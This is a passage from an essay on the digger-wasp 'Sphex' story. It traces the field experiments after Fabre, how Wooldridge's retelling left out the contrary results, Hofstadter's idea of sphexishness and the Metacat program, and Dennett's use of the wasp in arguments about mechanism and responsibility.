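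In 1931 H. G. Wells, his son G. P. Wells and the biologist Julian Huxley described both results in one paragraph of *The Science of Life*, a huge popular survey of biology. Keijzer reprints the paragraph. They first wrote that Fabre's experiments had "clearly shown" that most of the behaviour in question was machine-like. They described the forty trials and compared the wasp's actions to a set of cog-wheels, each starting the next and "permitting of no variation". Then they reported that the Peckhams had repeated the experiment with an American *Sphex* that was "not quite so automatic" and eventually dragged her prey straight in.

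The second result should have made Wells and his co-authors withdraw the cog-wheel comparison, or at least the claim that there was no variation, but they presented it as a minor qualification. The engineer Dean Wooldridge later used their book as a source and left the result out. Fabre had found both rigid and flexible colonies within a single French species, but Wells and his co-authors omitted the flexible one, so their readers could easily have supposed that French wasps were rigid and American ones were not.

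## Field experiments from 1941 to 1985

In 1931 the only evidence of how digger wasps behave in the cricket test was Fabre's stories, which contain few counts, and the Peckhams' record of a single wasp. Over the next fifty years several researchers repeated the test with better methods. The most thorough marked wasps with paint to tell them apart and followed each one for weeks, recording what it did. The test was a minor part of this work, and its results differ a lot between species. One species stopped repeating the visit after three or four trials, while another sometimes continued for twenty.

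### Baerends and the caterpillar hunters

Gerard Baerends was a student of Niko Tinbergen, one of the founders of ethology. He studied a small *Ammophila* that nests in colonies on Dutch heathland and feeds its larvae on caterpillars. He began the project with J. M. van Roon, whom he later married. In *Waarnemingen over de levenswijze van de kleine rupsendooder* (1938), they describe netting wasps at their nests, dabbing paint on the thorax and putting them back. With practice they could do this so gently that the wasps went straight on with their work. They watched about ten wasps at a time on a strip of ground six metres by one, from eight in the morning until six in the evening. After a few days they could recognise individuals without looking at the paint. Some wasps spent nearly the whole day digging in one place after another and only occasionally brought a caterpillar, while others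 worked efficiently throughout.

When one of these wasps comes home with a caterpillar, she puts it down beside the nest and removes her plug from the entrance. She goes into the chamber head first and often brings out a little more sand. She backs out, never turning round inside, then turns above ground until the tip of her abdomen is over the hole, takes hold of the caterpillar and pulls it in after her. She is usually out again within ten seconds unless she has an egg to lay.

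*Fortpflanzungsverhalten und Orientierung der Grabwespe Ammophila campestris Jur* (Baerends, 1941) included a version of the cricket test in which Baerends moved the caterpillar. According to Keijzer, Baerends could make a wasp repeat her digging and her trip into the nest up to twenty times. Eventually she skipped both steps. She let go of the caterpillar just long enough to turn round, took hold of it again and backed into the nest with it.

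Baerends explained this with a theory of ranked internal states, which he called *Stimmungen*, or moods. An animal in one of these states performs only the actions that belong to that state. "Drawing in the caterpillar" is a low-ranking state with few actions, so a wasp in that state has few ways of varying what she does. She can still stop the repetition by switching to another action in the same state.

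The theory fits the way the wasp escapes the repetition, because she turns and pulls as she would on any delivery, omitting only the digging and the trip below. But it does not explain why the switch can take as many as twenty trials rather than two. Baerends also suspected that much of the variability in wasps is only apparent, because the same innate behaviour looks different in different local circumstances. He left that question to further experiments.

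### Changing the contents of the nest

Baerends's best-known experiments concerned visits of another kind. Each of his wasps looked after several nests at once. *Het raadsel van de kleine rupsendooder* (1944), by Adriaanse and Baerends, divides the care of a nest into three phases. In the first, the wasp digs the nest, brings one caterpillar and lays an egg on it. She then works on another nest. The second and third phases each start with a visit without prey. In the second, she may then bring up to three caterpillars. In the third, she brings between three and seven and closes the nest for good.

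By 1938, Baerends and van Roon suspected that the wasp uses the visits without prey to find out whether the larva needs food. To test this, Baerends had to change what was in the nest before a visit and see whether the wasp acted differently. He first tried fine tweezers and hooks, but they damaged the entrance. He then replaced the real nest with a plaster one that he could open. He made the swap when a wasp came home with a caterpillar, because her urge to enter was strongest then. The wasps fed their larvae normally in the plaster nests as long as the ground around the entrance looked the same.

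When the wasp's next visit was one without prey, the changes had clear effects:

- If the larva was missing, or there was an egg in its place, she brought no more food.
- If there was a larva in place of the egg, she sometimes started to bring food abnormally early. An old larva made her skip the second phase and go straight to the third.
- If the stored caterpillars were missing, in many cases she brought more than anyone had seen a wasp bring to a natural nest.
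- If there were extra caterpillars, she often stopped early.
- If there was a cocoon, or a larva spinning one, she closed the nest for good.

These visits are inspections, because the wasp responds to the larva's age and the amount of food left. A single visit at the start of a phase determines how much she brings throughout that phase. Keijzer reports that the effect lasts through the day and even into the next, while the wasp is also working on other nests.

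When the wasp brought a caterpillar on her next visit, the changes usually had no effect. A wasp might bring four caterpillars in a row to a nest with no larva and then close it for good, even though Baerends removed each caterpillar after she delivered it. The only exception was the first delivery, when she lays her egg. If she found a strange caterpillar in the chamber then, she removed it before bringing in her own. If she found a larva, she put off laying and fed the larva first.

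This matters for the cricket test, which interrupts a visit with prey. The wasp enters the chamber on such a visit, but the larva and food there do not affect how much she brings afterwards. So in this species, the plaster nests do not show that the trip repeated in the cricket test is a check on the larva or its food. She may still be checking for something else, such as loose sand or an intruder.

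The plaster nests also provide some evidence on whether the robbed wasps that Fabre saw sealing empty nests had noticed the theft. Baerends's wasps could detect a missing larva, since they stopped feeding when they found one missing on a visit without prey. But the same loss didn't change their behavior in the middle of a series of deliveries. Testing them at only one of these points would have given a misleading picture of how flexible the species is.

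Baerends had called his wasp *Ammophila campestris*, but the name covered two species. A. Adriaanse marked wasps near Tilburg and found two types nesting side by side. One type dug a small pit beside the nest to get material for the plug, looked after one nest at a time, hunted sawfly larvae and finished in early August. The other type, which Baerends had studied, collected its plugs from the surface, looked after several nests, hunted mainly caterpillars and went on until early September. Both matched the published description of *A. campestris*. Wilcke later used small differences in features such as the hairs on the head to separate a new species, *A. adriaansei*, from *A. campestris*. Baerends's wasp belonged to the new species. Fabre had attributed the difference between his stubborn and flexible colonies to family lineage. The colonies could also have been two species that looked alike,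 although there is no direct evidence for that.

### Teschner and the turn

Walter Teschner thought the early reports were neither precise nor reliable enough to settle how fixed a wasp's behaviour is. He published his own study, *Starrheit und Variabilität im Verhalten von Grabwespen* ("Fixity and variability in the behaviour of digger wasps"), in 1959. Keijzer reports that Teschner found the same maximum of twenty repetitions in *A. adriaansei*, but never more than three or four in a related species, *A. sabulosa*.

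*A. sabulosa* has two ways of bringing in a caterpillar. Some wasps turn round inside the burrow, so they have a reason to go down again each time they have had to fetch the prey. Others come out backwards and turn above ground, as *A. adriaansei* does. A wasp that turns inside has to turn at the entrance instead to break the routine, which Teschner regarded as a new behaviour that the wasp had to learn. He pointed out that it is unclear from the older reports, including Fabre's, whether the wasps they describe also turned inside.

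Teschner's counts suggest that the need to turn does not explain how soon wasps stop repeating the routine, though it may explain why some go down again at all. If turning were the main reason for the repetition, wasps that turn inside should keep it up for longer than wasps that turn above ground. Both groups of *A. sabulosa* stopped after three or four trials, while *A. adriaansei*, which turns above ground, went on for up to twenty.

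Teschner also tested one *Podalonia affinis*, a wasp from a closely related genus that turns inside the nest. The wasp repeated the visit fifteen times. The test ended when she came up so quickly that she had hold of the caterpillar before Teschner could move it. She had not broken the routine, because the last delivery was ordinary. Like the result from Fabre's famous wasp, hers gives a minimum number of repetitions but no maximum.

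His most interesting observation came from outside his experiments. Some wasps nest on sandy slopes, where caterpillars slide away from the entrance on their own. Wasp 91 nested on a steep one. Six times she brought her caterpillar up to the opening, let go of it to turn round and failed to catch it before it slid. On the seventh attempt she held the caterpillar by the middle instead of the front end and dragged it up until it lay above the hole. She held it back with her legs while she turned, then took hold of it again and pulled it in.

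Teschner concluded that at least some individuals can develop new ways of dealing with a problem. Wasp 91's behaviour is better evidence for this than breaking the routine in the cricket test, where a wasp may only have to leave out a step. She changed her grip, where she put the caterpillar and what she did with her legs, and the changes worked together. But Teschner describes only one success by one wasp. He could not have known whether she had used the method before at the same nest, and she may have hit on it by chance after varying her grip. It would help to know whether she went straight to the new method with her next caterpillar.

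Baerends and Teschner both concluded that digger wasps are rigid in some respects and variable in others, but Baerends stressed the rigidity and Teschner the variability. Keijzer suggests that Baerends emphasised rigidity because it suited his theory of innate behaviour.

Two later studies supported Teschner, although neither adds much to the counts. In 1971 A. L. Steiner put the hunting wasp *Liris nigra* into unusual situations and found that she could start new kinds of behaviour in the right circumstances. He did not report a cricket test. He thought that earlier writers had overestimated how fixed such wasps' actions and their order are. In 1979 W. A. Ribi and L. Ribi reported that the Australian species *Sphex cognatus* repeats the visit several times and then takes the prey straight in.

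### Brockmann's thirty-one wasps

The largest cricket test was part of a five-year study of the great golden digger, the species the Peckhams had tested. Brockmann published the study in 1985 as *Provisioning Behavior of the Great Golden Digger Wasp*. In a paper on tool use from the same year, she reports watching 73 marked wasps of this species in Michigan, 33 in New Hampshire and 136 in Minnesota over five summers.

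Brockmann tested 31 wasps. According to Keijzer, she used sixteen positions around the nest entrance, at distances of 2, 4, 6 and 8 centimetres in each of four directions. One was the normal position, where the wasp had put the prey down herself. Brockmann placed the prey at each of the other fifteen in random order, then at the normal position.

Twelve wasps repeated the visit for all fifteen displaced positions. Ten broke the routine by pulling the prey in from one of those positions. Five gave up searching for the prey, and four did not finish for other reasons. When Brockmann later retested fourteen wasps, four repeated the visit throughout and five broke the routine. Keijzer gives no outcome for the remaining five.

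When the prey was finally back in its normal position, the wasp always pulled it in, probably because she did not have to fetch it. A great golden digger normally leaves her prey close to the hole with its head towards the entrance, so she can come up head first, take hold of the antennae and pull. Fetching it from anywhere else returns her to the stage of the routine at which she normally goes below. Several of the displaced positions were only 2 centimetres from the entrance, and even then twelve wasps went below again.

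The last trial also served as a check on the others, showing that the twelve persistent wasps had not lost interest in their prey and that the disturbance had not put them off delivering it. Because the normal position always came last, the wasps might have reached the limit of their persistence just then, but it is hard to believe that all twelve did so on exactly the sixteenth trial.

In the first test, the most common result was that the wasp repeated the visit throughout, but fewer than half of the wasps did so. The Peckhams' wasp, which broke the routine within eight trials on each of three days, was therefore not an anomaly. Another observer testing a single wasp of the same species could easily have reported that it repeated the visit fifteen times without breaking the routine.

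The retest could have shown whether persistence is a lasting trait of individual wasps, but Keijzer does not report whether the four wasps that repeated throughout the retest had also done so the first time. Placing the prey at random positions may also have made the wasps more persistent. If the urge to enter the burrow weakens when the same thing happens repeatedly, putting the prey in a new place each time could slow that weakening.

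The table gives the results of all these tests, along with those of Fabre and the Peckhams. A dash means Keijzer gives no number of wasps.

| Study | Wasp | Number tested | Repeated visits | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabre, 1879 | Yellow-winged Sphex, first colony | One, plus others he did not count | About 40 for one wasp | Fabre stopped the test; none of the others broke the routine |
| Fabre, 1879 | Yellow-winged Sphex, second colony | Several, not counted | Two or three for the first wasp | Broke the routine, some sooner than others |
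| Fabre, 1879 | Yellow-winged Sphex, third colony | Not counted | "Indefinitely" | None broke the routine |
| Peckhams, 1900 | Great golden digger | 1, on three days | 4, 3 and 7 | Broke the routine each day |
| Baerends, 1941 | *Ammophila adriaansei* | – | Up to 20 | Broke the routine |
| Teschner, 1959 | *Ammophila adriaansei* | – | Up to 20 | Broke the routine |
| Teschner, 1959 | *Ammophila sabulosa* | – | Up to 3 or 4 | Broke the routine |
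| Teschner, 1959 | *Podalonia affinis* | 1 | 15 | Seized the prey before Teschner could move it |
| Ribi and Ribi, 1979 | *Sphex cognatus* | – | Several | Broke the routine |
| Brockmann, 1985 | Great golden digger | 31 | 15 for the most persistent wasps | 12 repeated throughout, 10 broke the routine, 5 gave up, 4 did not finish |
| Brockmann, 1985, retest | Great golden digger | 14 | No count given | 4 repeated throughout, 5 broke the routine, no outcome given for 5 |

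The species in the table differ, but so do the methods, and only Brockmann's rows show how many wasps behaved in each way. The figures for *Ammophila* are maximums, so most wasps in those tests may have broken the routine much sooner.

### What the visit is for

Brockmann thought that the repetition had an "obvious, adaptive explanation". She listed six natural reasons why prey may be missing when a wasp comes up, so wasps also lose prey without an experimenter's interference. But a wasp could respond sensibly to missing prey without making another trip below, so whether the repetition is useful depends on what that trip does for the wasp.

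The wasp may go down into the nest to gather information, such as whether it is safe, or to get into position to pull the prey in. Positioning would explain the repetition more easily, because she would need to get back into place each time she had fetched the prey. She would seldom learn anything new by checking the nest again a few seconds later.

Turning round is one such function, and Teschner had seen wasps do it. The Peckhams had seen their great golden digger turn inside too, and NC State University describes the visit the same way. But turning cannot be the purpose in *A. adriaansei*, which never turns inside. In that species the wasp often brings out sand after she has opened the nest, so the trip may help her clear the way for the caterpillar. That makes sense for the first visit, but a tenth visit would help only if more sand had fallen in.

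Brockmann's own explanation, that prey easily jams if the wasp pulls it in backwards, is also about position. A grasshopper has to go round a right-angled corner to reach the brood chamber. By putting the prey back in its usual place and going below, the wasp can pull it in by the antennae, head first. This would explain why the wasp positions the prey so carefully, and why she does so again every time somebody moves it. Brockmann knew these nests very well, and her explanation is probably the best one for this species.

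The idea that the visit helps keep prey from getting stuck still rests mainly on the shape of the nest. The Peckhams' wasp got her grasshopper in without a visit on three days, and ten of Brockmann's wasps pulled their prey in after skipping the visit, so a jam is not inevitable. Comparing how often prey gets stuck with and without the visit would test the explanation. Even a small difference could matter, because a wasp whose grasshopper jams might lose both her prey and the burrow. The explanation also fits some species better than others. *A. adriaansei* has a chamber only about three centimetres below the surface, yet she can be more persistent than *A. sabulosa*.

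Teschner mentioned parasites as another possible reason for the visit. They are a danger. Baerends and van Roon once saw a parasitic fly sitting on the edge of a nest while the wasp was inside with her caterpillar, and the wasp chased it away as soon as she came up. But this fly was waiting outside, like the ones Fabre described.

Later work makes it doubtful that a short visit would reveal a fresh attack. Rosenheim (2021) describes a 2004 experiment by Field and Brace on *Ammophila pubescens*, another name for Baerends's wasp. The mother did not recognise newly deposited larvae of the parasitic fly *Metopia*. She abandoned the nest only after the parasite had been there for a day, long enough to kill her egg. *Deconstructing the nesting cycle of a progressive provisioning wasp* also describes mothers abandoning parasitised nests, but following the separate inspections they make two or three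 days after laying. If a wasp cannot detect a fly larva that has just arrived, checking the nest every few seconds will not protect her egg.

The last possibility is that another wasp is inside. Great golden diggers face this risk because they nest close together, sometimes share a burrow, and leave the main tunnel open while they hunt. Two females that meet inside will fight. A wasp that backed in with a grasshopper in her jaws would be badly placed to deal with a rival, so it makes sense to look first. *Ammophila* plugs her nest before she leaves, but that does not always keep neighbours out. In August 1936 Baerends and van Roon watched one marked wasp dig into another's nest and then close it again.

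Looking for rivals would explain the wasp's first visit to the nest better than the repeated ones. A neighbour could enter while the wasp fetches her prey, but the wasp is only a few centimetres away, so the chance is presumably small. If rivals were the main reason for the visits, wasps in crowded colonies should repeat them more often than wasps that nest apart. *A. adriaansei*, which nests in colonies, was more persistent than *A. sabulosa*, which usually nests further from its neighbours. But these are only two species, and they differ in many other ways.

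The visit may well have more than one function, and the functions may differ between species. A single visit could also be useful without fifteen being any more useful. Natural selection would do little to remove the extra visits if each took only a few seconds and wasps seldom had to make many in a row.

### How unusual is a run of forty?

Brockmann stopped after fifteen displaced positions, so her results do not show how many wasps would have reached Fabre's forty. A simple calculation gives a rough, illustrative estimate, but it assumes that every wasp has the same chance of breaking the routine on every trial.

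Leave out the nine wasps that gave up or did not finish. Of the other 22, twelve lasted fifteen trials. If the chance of breaking the routine on any one trial is *p*, the chance of lasting fifteen is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself fifteen times:

(1 − *p*)^15 = 12/22, which gives *p* ≈ 0.04

If a wasp has about a 4 percent chance of stopping on each trial, about one wasp in five would last forty trials (0.96^40 ≈ 0.2).

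The estimate is very uncertain, partly because it is based on only 22 wasps. A 95 percent confidence interval for the share that lasts fifteen trials runs from about 35 to 73 percent, which would put the share that reaches forty between about 6 and 43 percent. The estimate also leaves out nine wasps. If the five that gave up are counted as having ended their runs, it falls from one in five to about one in nine.

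The assumption of a constant chance could be wrong in either direction. If the urge to go below weakens with each trial, the chance of breaking the routine would rise and fewer wasps would reach forty trials. If some wasps break the routine easily and others never do, more would reach forty. In the extreme case, all twelve persistent wasps would have gone on forever, and the share would be 55 percent. The position of the prey may also matter, since a wasp might be more willing to pull it in directly from some places than from others.

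The figure of 4 percent does not hold for every species. At that rate, about 85 percent of wasps would still be repeating the visit after the fourth trial, but Teschner's *A. sabulosa* never went beyond three or four trials. Fabre's yellow-winged Sphex could differ from the great golden digger just as much.

Still, the calculation shows that a wasp that repeats the routine forty times may still be able to break it. If every wasp had a small chance of breaking the routine each time, an observer who tested ten wasps for long enough would expect about two to reach forty repetitions. If he then described only the most persistent one, his readers would get the impression that it could not behave differently.

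The same calculation does not explain the difference between Fabre's colonies. At 4 percent a trial, only about a third of wasps would break the routine within ten trials. If Fabre tested only four wasps in his flexible colony, the chance that all four would break it within ten trials is about one in eighty. He did not report how many wasps he tested or how many trials each took, but he wrote that one neighbour after another saw through his trick. Those wasps were probably more likely to break the routine than the ones in his other two colonies, whether because of their ancestry, their species or the ground they nested in.

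## Wooldridge's retelling and Hofstadter's word

Dean Wooldridge was an engineer who co-founded an aerospace company, the Ramo-Wooldridge Corporation, in 1953. He turned to science and writing in 1962. His 1963 book *The Machinery of the Brain*, a readable introduction to recent brain research, contains the version of the wasp story that most cognitive scientists know. Wooldridge did not work on insects and gave no source for the story. Keijzer traced it to *The Science of Life*, the 1931 survey by Wells, Huxley and Wells, which Wooldridge listed among the general references for his chapter.

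### From one wasp to all of them

The wording leaves little doubt that Keijzer found the right source. In both books the wasp leaves her cricket on the threshold, goes in to see that "all is well", and never thinks of "pulling the cricket straight in". But Wooldridge's version differs in several ways:

| Point | Wells, Huxley and Wells, 1931 | Wooldridge, 1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Experimenter | Fabre | Not named |
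| Reason for the visit | "Apparently" to see that all is well | To see that all is well |
| Response to the moved cricket | What Fabre's wasp did, in the past tense | What "the wasp" does, in the present tense |
| Forty repetitions | Fabre's result | Happened "on one occasion" |
| The Peckhams' wasp | Eventually dragged her prey straight in | Left out |
| Comparison | A set of cog-wheels | A set of computer subroutines |

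The change of tense turned one animal's behaviour into a habit of the whole genus. Wells and his co-authors had also generalised from Fabre's wasp, but they told readers that another wasp had behaved differently and gave them two names to look up. Wooldridge left out both the exception and the names. As Keijzer points out, many of his readers worked in fields such as control theory, knew little about insects and were unlikely to investigate.

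Dropping "apparently" also made the wasp look more foolish, because it ruled out other purposes, such as turning round, that would give her a better reason to repeat the trip.

Wooldridge made smaller mistakes too. His wasp stores one cricket rather than several, and lays "eggs" beside it rather than a single egg. He also compared the paralysed cricket, which is still alive, to food in a deepfreeze.

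Wooldridge's main addition was the comparison with a computer. He wrote that the behaviour has "the earmarks of a set of subroutines" held in permanent memory and triggered by certain conditions in the input. A subroutine is a block of instructions that a program can run repeatedly. This account of the wasp is much the same as describing a series of fixed action patterns, with the position of the cricket triggering each step.

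This explains the repetition, but a programmer could just as easily add a counter that skips the visit after four failures. The Peckhams' wasp, which skipped it on the fifth trial, is therefore as easy to compare to a computer as Fabre's. Wooldridge left out the Peckhams' result, which made the wasp a simpler machine. But he wanted to show that mechanisms can produce intelligence, including human intelligence, and a mechanism that changes its response would have been a better example of that.

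### Sphexishness and antisphexishness

Wooldridge used the passage again in *Mechanical Man* (1968), with minor changes of wording. Hofstadter first quoted that version in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), his book about self-reference and the mind, where he called the wasp's behaviour hard-wired. He allowed that her brain might contain rudimentary symbols, but he thought she had nothing like the human ability to see several events as examples of a new kind, or to imagine what would happen if she acted differently. Later in the book he wrote that noticing the repetition would mean stepping slightly outside the system, and wondered which repetitions people fail to notice in their own lives.

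Hofstadter had no special word for this until 1982, when he returned to the wasp in his *Scientific American* column. ProQuest lists a column from that year called "Can inspiration be mechanized?", and he reprinted the piece in *Metamagical Themas* (1985) as "On the Seeming Paradox of Mechanizing Creativity". The passage about the wasp also circulates separately as *Sphex*. It opens with the question of which kinds of objects have concepts stored inside them, then quotes Wooldridge at length.

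Hofstadter found "something supremely unconscious" in the wasp's behaviour, the opposite of what people feel themselves to be. He proposed calling this quality "sphexishness" and its opposite "antisphexishness", and suggested that consciousness is "simply the possession of antisphexishness to the highest possible degree".

Hofstadter gave no stricter definition, but his argument depends on a sphexish creature repeating a routine without noticing that it is doing so. Outward repetition is not enough. He joked that perhaps the experimenter was the one in a rut, but Fabre, who moved a cricket about forty times, knew he was repeating himself, had a reason for it and stopped when he ran out of patience.

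Accounts differ on who coined the noun "sphexishness". World Wide Words' *Sphexish* credits Hofstadter with the adjective in 1982 and the philosopher Daniel Dennett with the noun in 1984. The evidence favours Hofstadter for both. He introduces the noun in his own essay with the words "I propose to call", and Keijzer describes Dennett's 1984 book as using Hofstadter's notion. In 2003 Dennett himself credited Hofstadter with the adjective. The quoted words come from the 1985 reprint, so Hofstadter could in theory have added the noun after Dennett's book appeared, but he would hardly have written "I propose" about a word Dennett had already published. World Wide Words also defines antisphexishness as free will, whereas Hofstadter defined it as the opposite of sphexishness and connected it with consciousness.

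Other writers have used the word more narrowly. In *Sphexishness, Epistemic Bounds, and A Priori Psychology*, Smith describes an observer who at first finds the wasp prudent, then stupidly over-cautious, and after a few dozen repetitions stops judging her reasons at all. For Smith, sphexish behaviour only appears to have reasons, which makes it different from behaviour with bad reasons. That suggests a sharper line than Hofstadter's, since he allowed for degrees of sphexishness.

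### The regress of self-watching

Hofstadter's argument begins with the point that noticing a repetition takes more than perceiving the world. The wasp registers each time that her cricket has moved, since she goes and fetches it. To notice that she is in a loop, she would also need to monitor herself, or "self-watch", which requires some record of what she has just done and a way to compare one round with another.

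Comparing one round with another is difficult because no two are exactly alike. The cricket may lie at a slightly different angle, or two centimetres further left. If a self-watcher looks only for exact repetition, it will miss nearly every rut, but if it accepts a loose resemblance, it will interrupt useful repetition. A wasp digging a burrow, for example, has to make the same movements hundreds of times to finish her nest.

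The watcher can get stuck too. Elton (1993), in *Towards Artificial Creativity*, gives an example from art, although he does not discuss the wasp. The Dada artists of the early twentieth century used chance to escape their own habits. One of them, Hans Arp, tore up a drawing that had frustrated him, liked the pattern the scraps made on the floor and pasted them down that way. But an audience can come to expect such surprises, and using chance then becomes another predictable habit, which the artist has to notice before escaping it.

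Adding a second watcher to monitor the first only moves the problem, because the second may have a blind spot of its own. Hofstadter called the repeated escape from ruts "jootsing", from "jumping out of the system", and compared it to diagonalization, the method behind Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Alan Turing's use of the same method is closer to the wasp. Suppose that a program *W* could examine any other program and correctly predict whether it will run forever. A programmer could then write a program *D* that runs *W* on *D* itself and does the opposite:

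- If *W* predicts that *D* will run forever, *D* stops.
- If *W* predicts that *D* will stop, *D* runs forever.

Either way, *W* is wrong about *D*. The programmer can patch *W* to handle *D* correctly, but the same trick then produces a new program that the patched version gets wrong. So no program can detect every endless loop.

Turing's proof assumes unlimited memory, which brains do not have. In a finite machine, the difficulty is size. A machine with *n* on-off switches has 2^*n* possible states. If it runs by fixed rules and nothing disturbs it, it must eventually return to an earlier state and then repeat the same cycle forever. An outside observer with enough memory could detect the repetition, but the machine cannot keep a full history of its own states, because a single entry would take up all *n* switches.

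Rickles, in *The ‘No-Jootsing Theorem’ and the Nature of Consciousness*, argues that any mind has a similar limit. To consider itself, a mind has to separate the part that looks from the part it looks at, so it never sees the whole of itself. Rickles says Hofstadter thought jootsing might be unique to human consciousness. But in the passage Rickles quotes, Hofstadter applied the limit to both computers and finite brains, and he looked forward to a day when the eyes of computers would open onto "whole new worlds of beauty".

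Hofstadter concluded that freedom from ruts comes in degrees and that people have ruts too. He wrote that an artist with an individual style is sphexish to that extent, "trapped within invisible, intangible, but inescapable boundaries of mental space".

The regress does not quite prove this, because it shows only that no finite system can escape every possible rut, and a person meets a limited number of situations in a lifetime. Smith makes this point against a similar argument of Dennett's, multiplying the nanoseconds in the longest human life by the cubic angstroms within thirty parsecs of Earth, and then by the number of physical states each could be in. The result is enormous but finite, so in principle a finite mechanism could have a suitable response to everything. Smith recognises that a mechanism small enough to fit in a skull might not be able to do this. We have better evidence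 that people get into ruts from observing them.

Style is a doubtful example, though. A painter may know that she is painting her twentieth haystack and have good reasons to paint it. She has noticed the repetition, so she is not like the wasp, even if her friends would recognise any picture she could paint as hers. Hofstadter used one word both for failing to notice a routine and for being unable to leave a certain range of possibilities. The wasp story is striking because the wasp doesn't notice its routine, whereas being confined to a range of possibilities is true of everyone, and probably of every possible mind.

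### Metacat

Hofstadter's research group later built a program around self-watching. It grew out of Copycat, which Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell had written to solve analogy problems with strings of letters. For example, if *abc* changes to *abd*, how should *xyz* change? Many small procedures called codelets work on the strings in parallel and build an interpretation, partly at random. The randomness falls as the interpretation becomes more orderly.

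Copycat usually tries to replace *z* with the next letter, which does not exist in its alphabet. Marshall (2002) writes in *Metacat* that it often repeats this attempt, sometimes thirty or forty times, before it stumbles on another answer, such as *xyd*. It has no memory of its earlier attempts.

Copycat therefore shows that a system can break out of a loop without noticing that it was in one. After thirty failures it tries a new approach because a random choice happens to go the other way, but someone who watched only its behaviour might conclude that it had understood the problem. A wasp that skips the inspection visit after several trials could also be doing so by chance.

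In *Beyond Copycat*, Marshall and Hofstadter (1996) proposed a self-watching successor to Copycat, which James Marshall built for his doctorate under Hofstadter. In *Metacat*, Marshall (1999) defined self-watching as a system's ability to observe and explicitly characterise its own perceptual processes. The program is still available, and Marshall's *Metacat Home Page* dates version 1.2 to August 2016.

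Metacat records the main events of each run in a Temporal Trace, which leaves out nearly all the detail. In one run on the *xyz* problem, Marshall counted 1,558 codelets but only twelve recorded events. The program made a rule that changes the last letter to its successor, and failed. It made a second rule, but tried the first one again and failed again. Then it made another rule and answered *xyd*.

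With each failure, Metacat also stores the ideas, or "themes", behind the interpretation that led to it. One theme might be that letters in the same position correspond, so that *a* goes with *x* and *c* with *z*. Codelets called Jootsers search the record for similar failures, and the more there are, the more likely a Jootser is to act. It then gives the themes shared by those failures a strongly negative value, which discourages any interpretation based on them. Once the same-position theme is discouraged, the program may treat *xyz* as a mirror image of *abc*. It then changes the first letter instead of the last, moves it back in the alphabet instead of forward, and gets *wyz*.

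Marshall also describes a run in which this failed. The problem was to change *abbbc* in the way that *eqe* changes to *qeq*. Metacat made two rules for the change:

- Swap the letters.
- Change the first letter to *q*, the middle letter to *e* and the last letter to *q*.

The program preferred the first rule because it is more abstract. But *abbbc* has three different letters, so no simple swap is possible. The program first failed at around step 1,100 and kept trying to swap the letters for another 3,000 steps. At step 4,280 a Jootser detected the pattern and suppressed one theme. The program reinterpreted the string and made a new rule, but neither helped. A second Jootser then suppressed two themes at once, which left the program almost nothing to build with. It failed again, and then once more after a third attempt to suppress themes achieved nothing.

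By then Metacat was in a new loop, made up of its attempts to escape the old one. Those attempts were also in the record, and at step 5,933 a Jootser detected them. The program printed "this is getting boring, I can't think of anything else to try" and stopped.

This deals neatly with a watcher that gets stuck. Marshall needed no second watcher, because the record includes the first one's interventions and the same codelets can find repetition there too. Metacat avoids looping forever by giving up. But the record covers only one run and only the kinds of event Marshall chose to include, so the Jootsers would miss any repetition outside those limits.

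Detecting the loop also did not solve the problem. Metacat had made the second rule before it first failed, and that rule would have given the answer *qeeeq*, but the program stopped without trying it. Marshall's 2002 paper explains the mechanism clearly but does not report how often Metacat solves problems on which Copycat gets stuck.

### Noticing without feeling

Hofstadter identified consciousness with a very high degree of antisphexishness. If he was right, any system with that degree of antisphexishness feels something, and no creature with feelings is thoroughly stuck in a routine.

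Metacat detects its own repeated failures and has printed that it was bored, but it is hard to believe that it was. Hofstadter could reply that Metacat is very low on the scale, since it can detect only a few kinds of repetition in a tiny world of letters. A fairer test would be whether an imaginary program would feel anything if it could detect every rut a person can, in any part of life, and change course at least as well.

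People who think consciousness depends only on how a system is organised may well say yes. Hofstadter was one of them. Marshall quotes him writing in 1995 that brains are conscious because of "the special way they are organized". By then he thought it critical that brains have concepts connecting each situation to earlier experience, and that they monitor themselves in a way that produces a complex model of the self. But somebody who doubts that organisation is enough can accept everything he wrote about loops and still ask why detecting them should feel like anything, which his definition does not explain. Physics World's *Going loopy over consciousness*, a review of his later book *I Am a Strange Loop* (2007), reports his disappointment that readers had not recognised *Gödel, Escher, Bach* as an explanation of consciousness. The reviewer loved the earlier book but found the new one ultimately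 unconvincing.

People who have feelings can still get stuck repeating themselves. During an attack of transient global amnesia, a temporary loss of memory that usually lasts a few hours, a person may ask the same question every few minutes without realising that somebody has already answered it. The person is awake and often frightened. Some people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, by contrast, know that they have already checked the door several times and that it is locked, but find it hard to stop going back to check it.

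Hofstadter could reasonably reply that these people are still highly antisphexish in other ways. The person with amnesia can follow a conversation and would soon notice if somebody else kept repeating a question. But this reply implies that being stuck in one loop is very weak evidence about whether a creature is conscious, including a wasp with a cricket.

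## Dennett, free will and human rigidity

Hofstadter used the wasp to ask what makes a creature conscious. Daniel Dennett, who did as much as Hofstadter to spread the story, was more interested in whether a creature can act for a reason if purely mechanical causes produce everything it does. He also asked whether humans can act for reasons if the wasp can't.

### A wasp in an argument about responsibility

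Dennett first quoted Wooldridge's passage in *Mechanism and Responsibility* (1973), an essay on moral responsibility. In it, he imagined a man who never says the word "father". A psychoanalyst suspects unconscious hatred, and a layman suspects a bet. Then a neurosurgeon finds a tiny lesion in the speech centre of the man's brain, which rules out both explanations. The man had no reason for avoiding the word, so nobody can hold him responsible for it.

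Some philosophers thought that every mechanical explanation of behaviour would have this effect. In *The Conceivability of Mechanism* (1968), Norman Malcolm argued that a complete theory of the nervous system would leave no room for intentions as causes of what people do. Nobody could then assert that the theory was true, because asserting is an intentional act. But he admitted at the end that he was not entirely convinced that mechanical and intentional explanations exclude each other, and he hoped somebody would show that they are compatible.

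Dennett described three ways of predicting what a chess computer will do. From the "physical stance", an observer works out the effects of electrical currents in its parts. From the "design stance", she relies on knowing how the program is meant to work and assumes that nothing has broken. From the "Intentional stance", she asks what move a reasonable player would make. The first two stances assume neither that the computer is rational nor that it is irrational. A desk calculator's wiring makes it show 108 when asked for 18 times 6, and 108 is still the right answer. In the same way, a person's act can have mechanical causes and be a reasonable thing to do.

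Dennett thinks the lesion is a misleading example because it explains the man's silence so simply. If it took twenty volumes of fine print to explain how a man's behaviour is controlled, calling the control "merely" mechanical would no longer belittle it.

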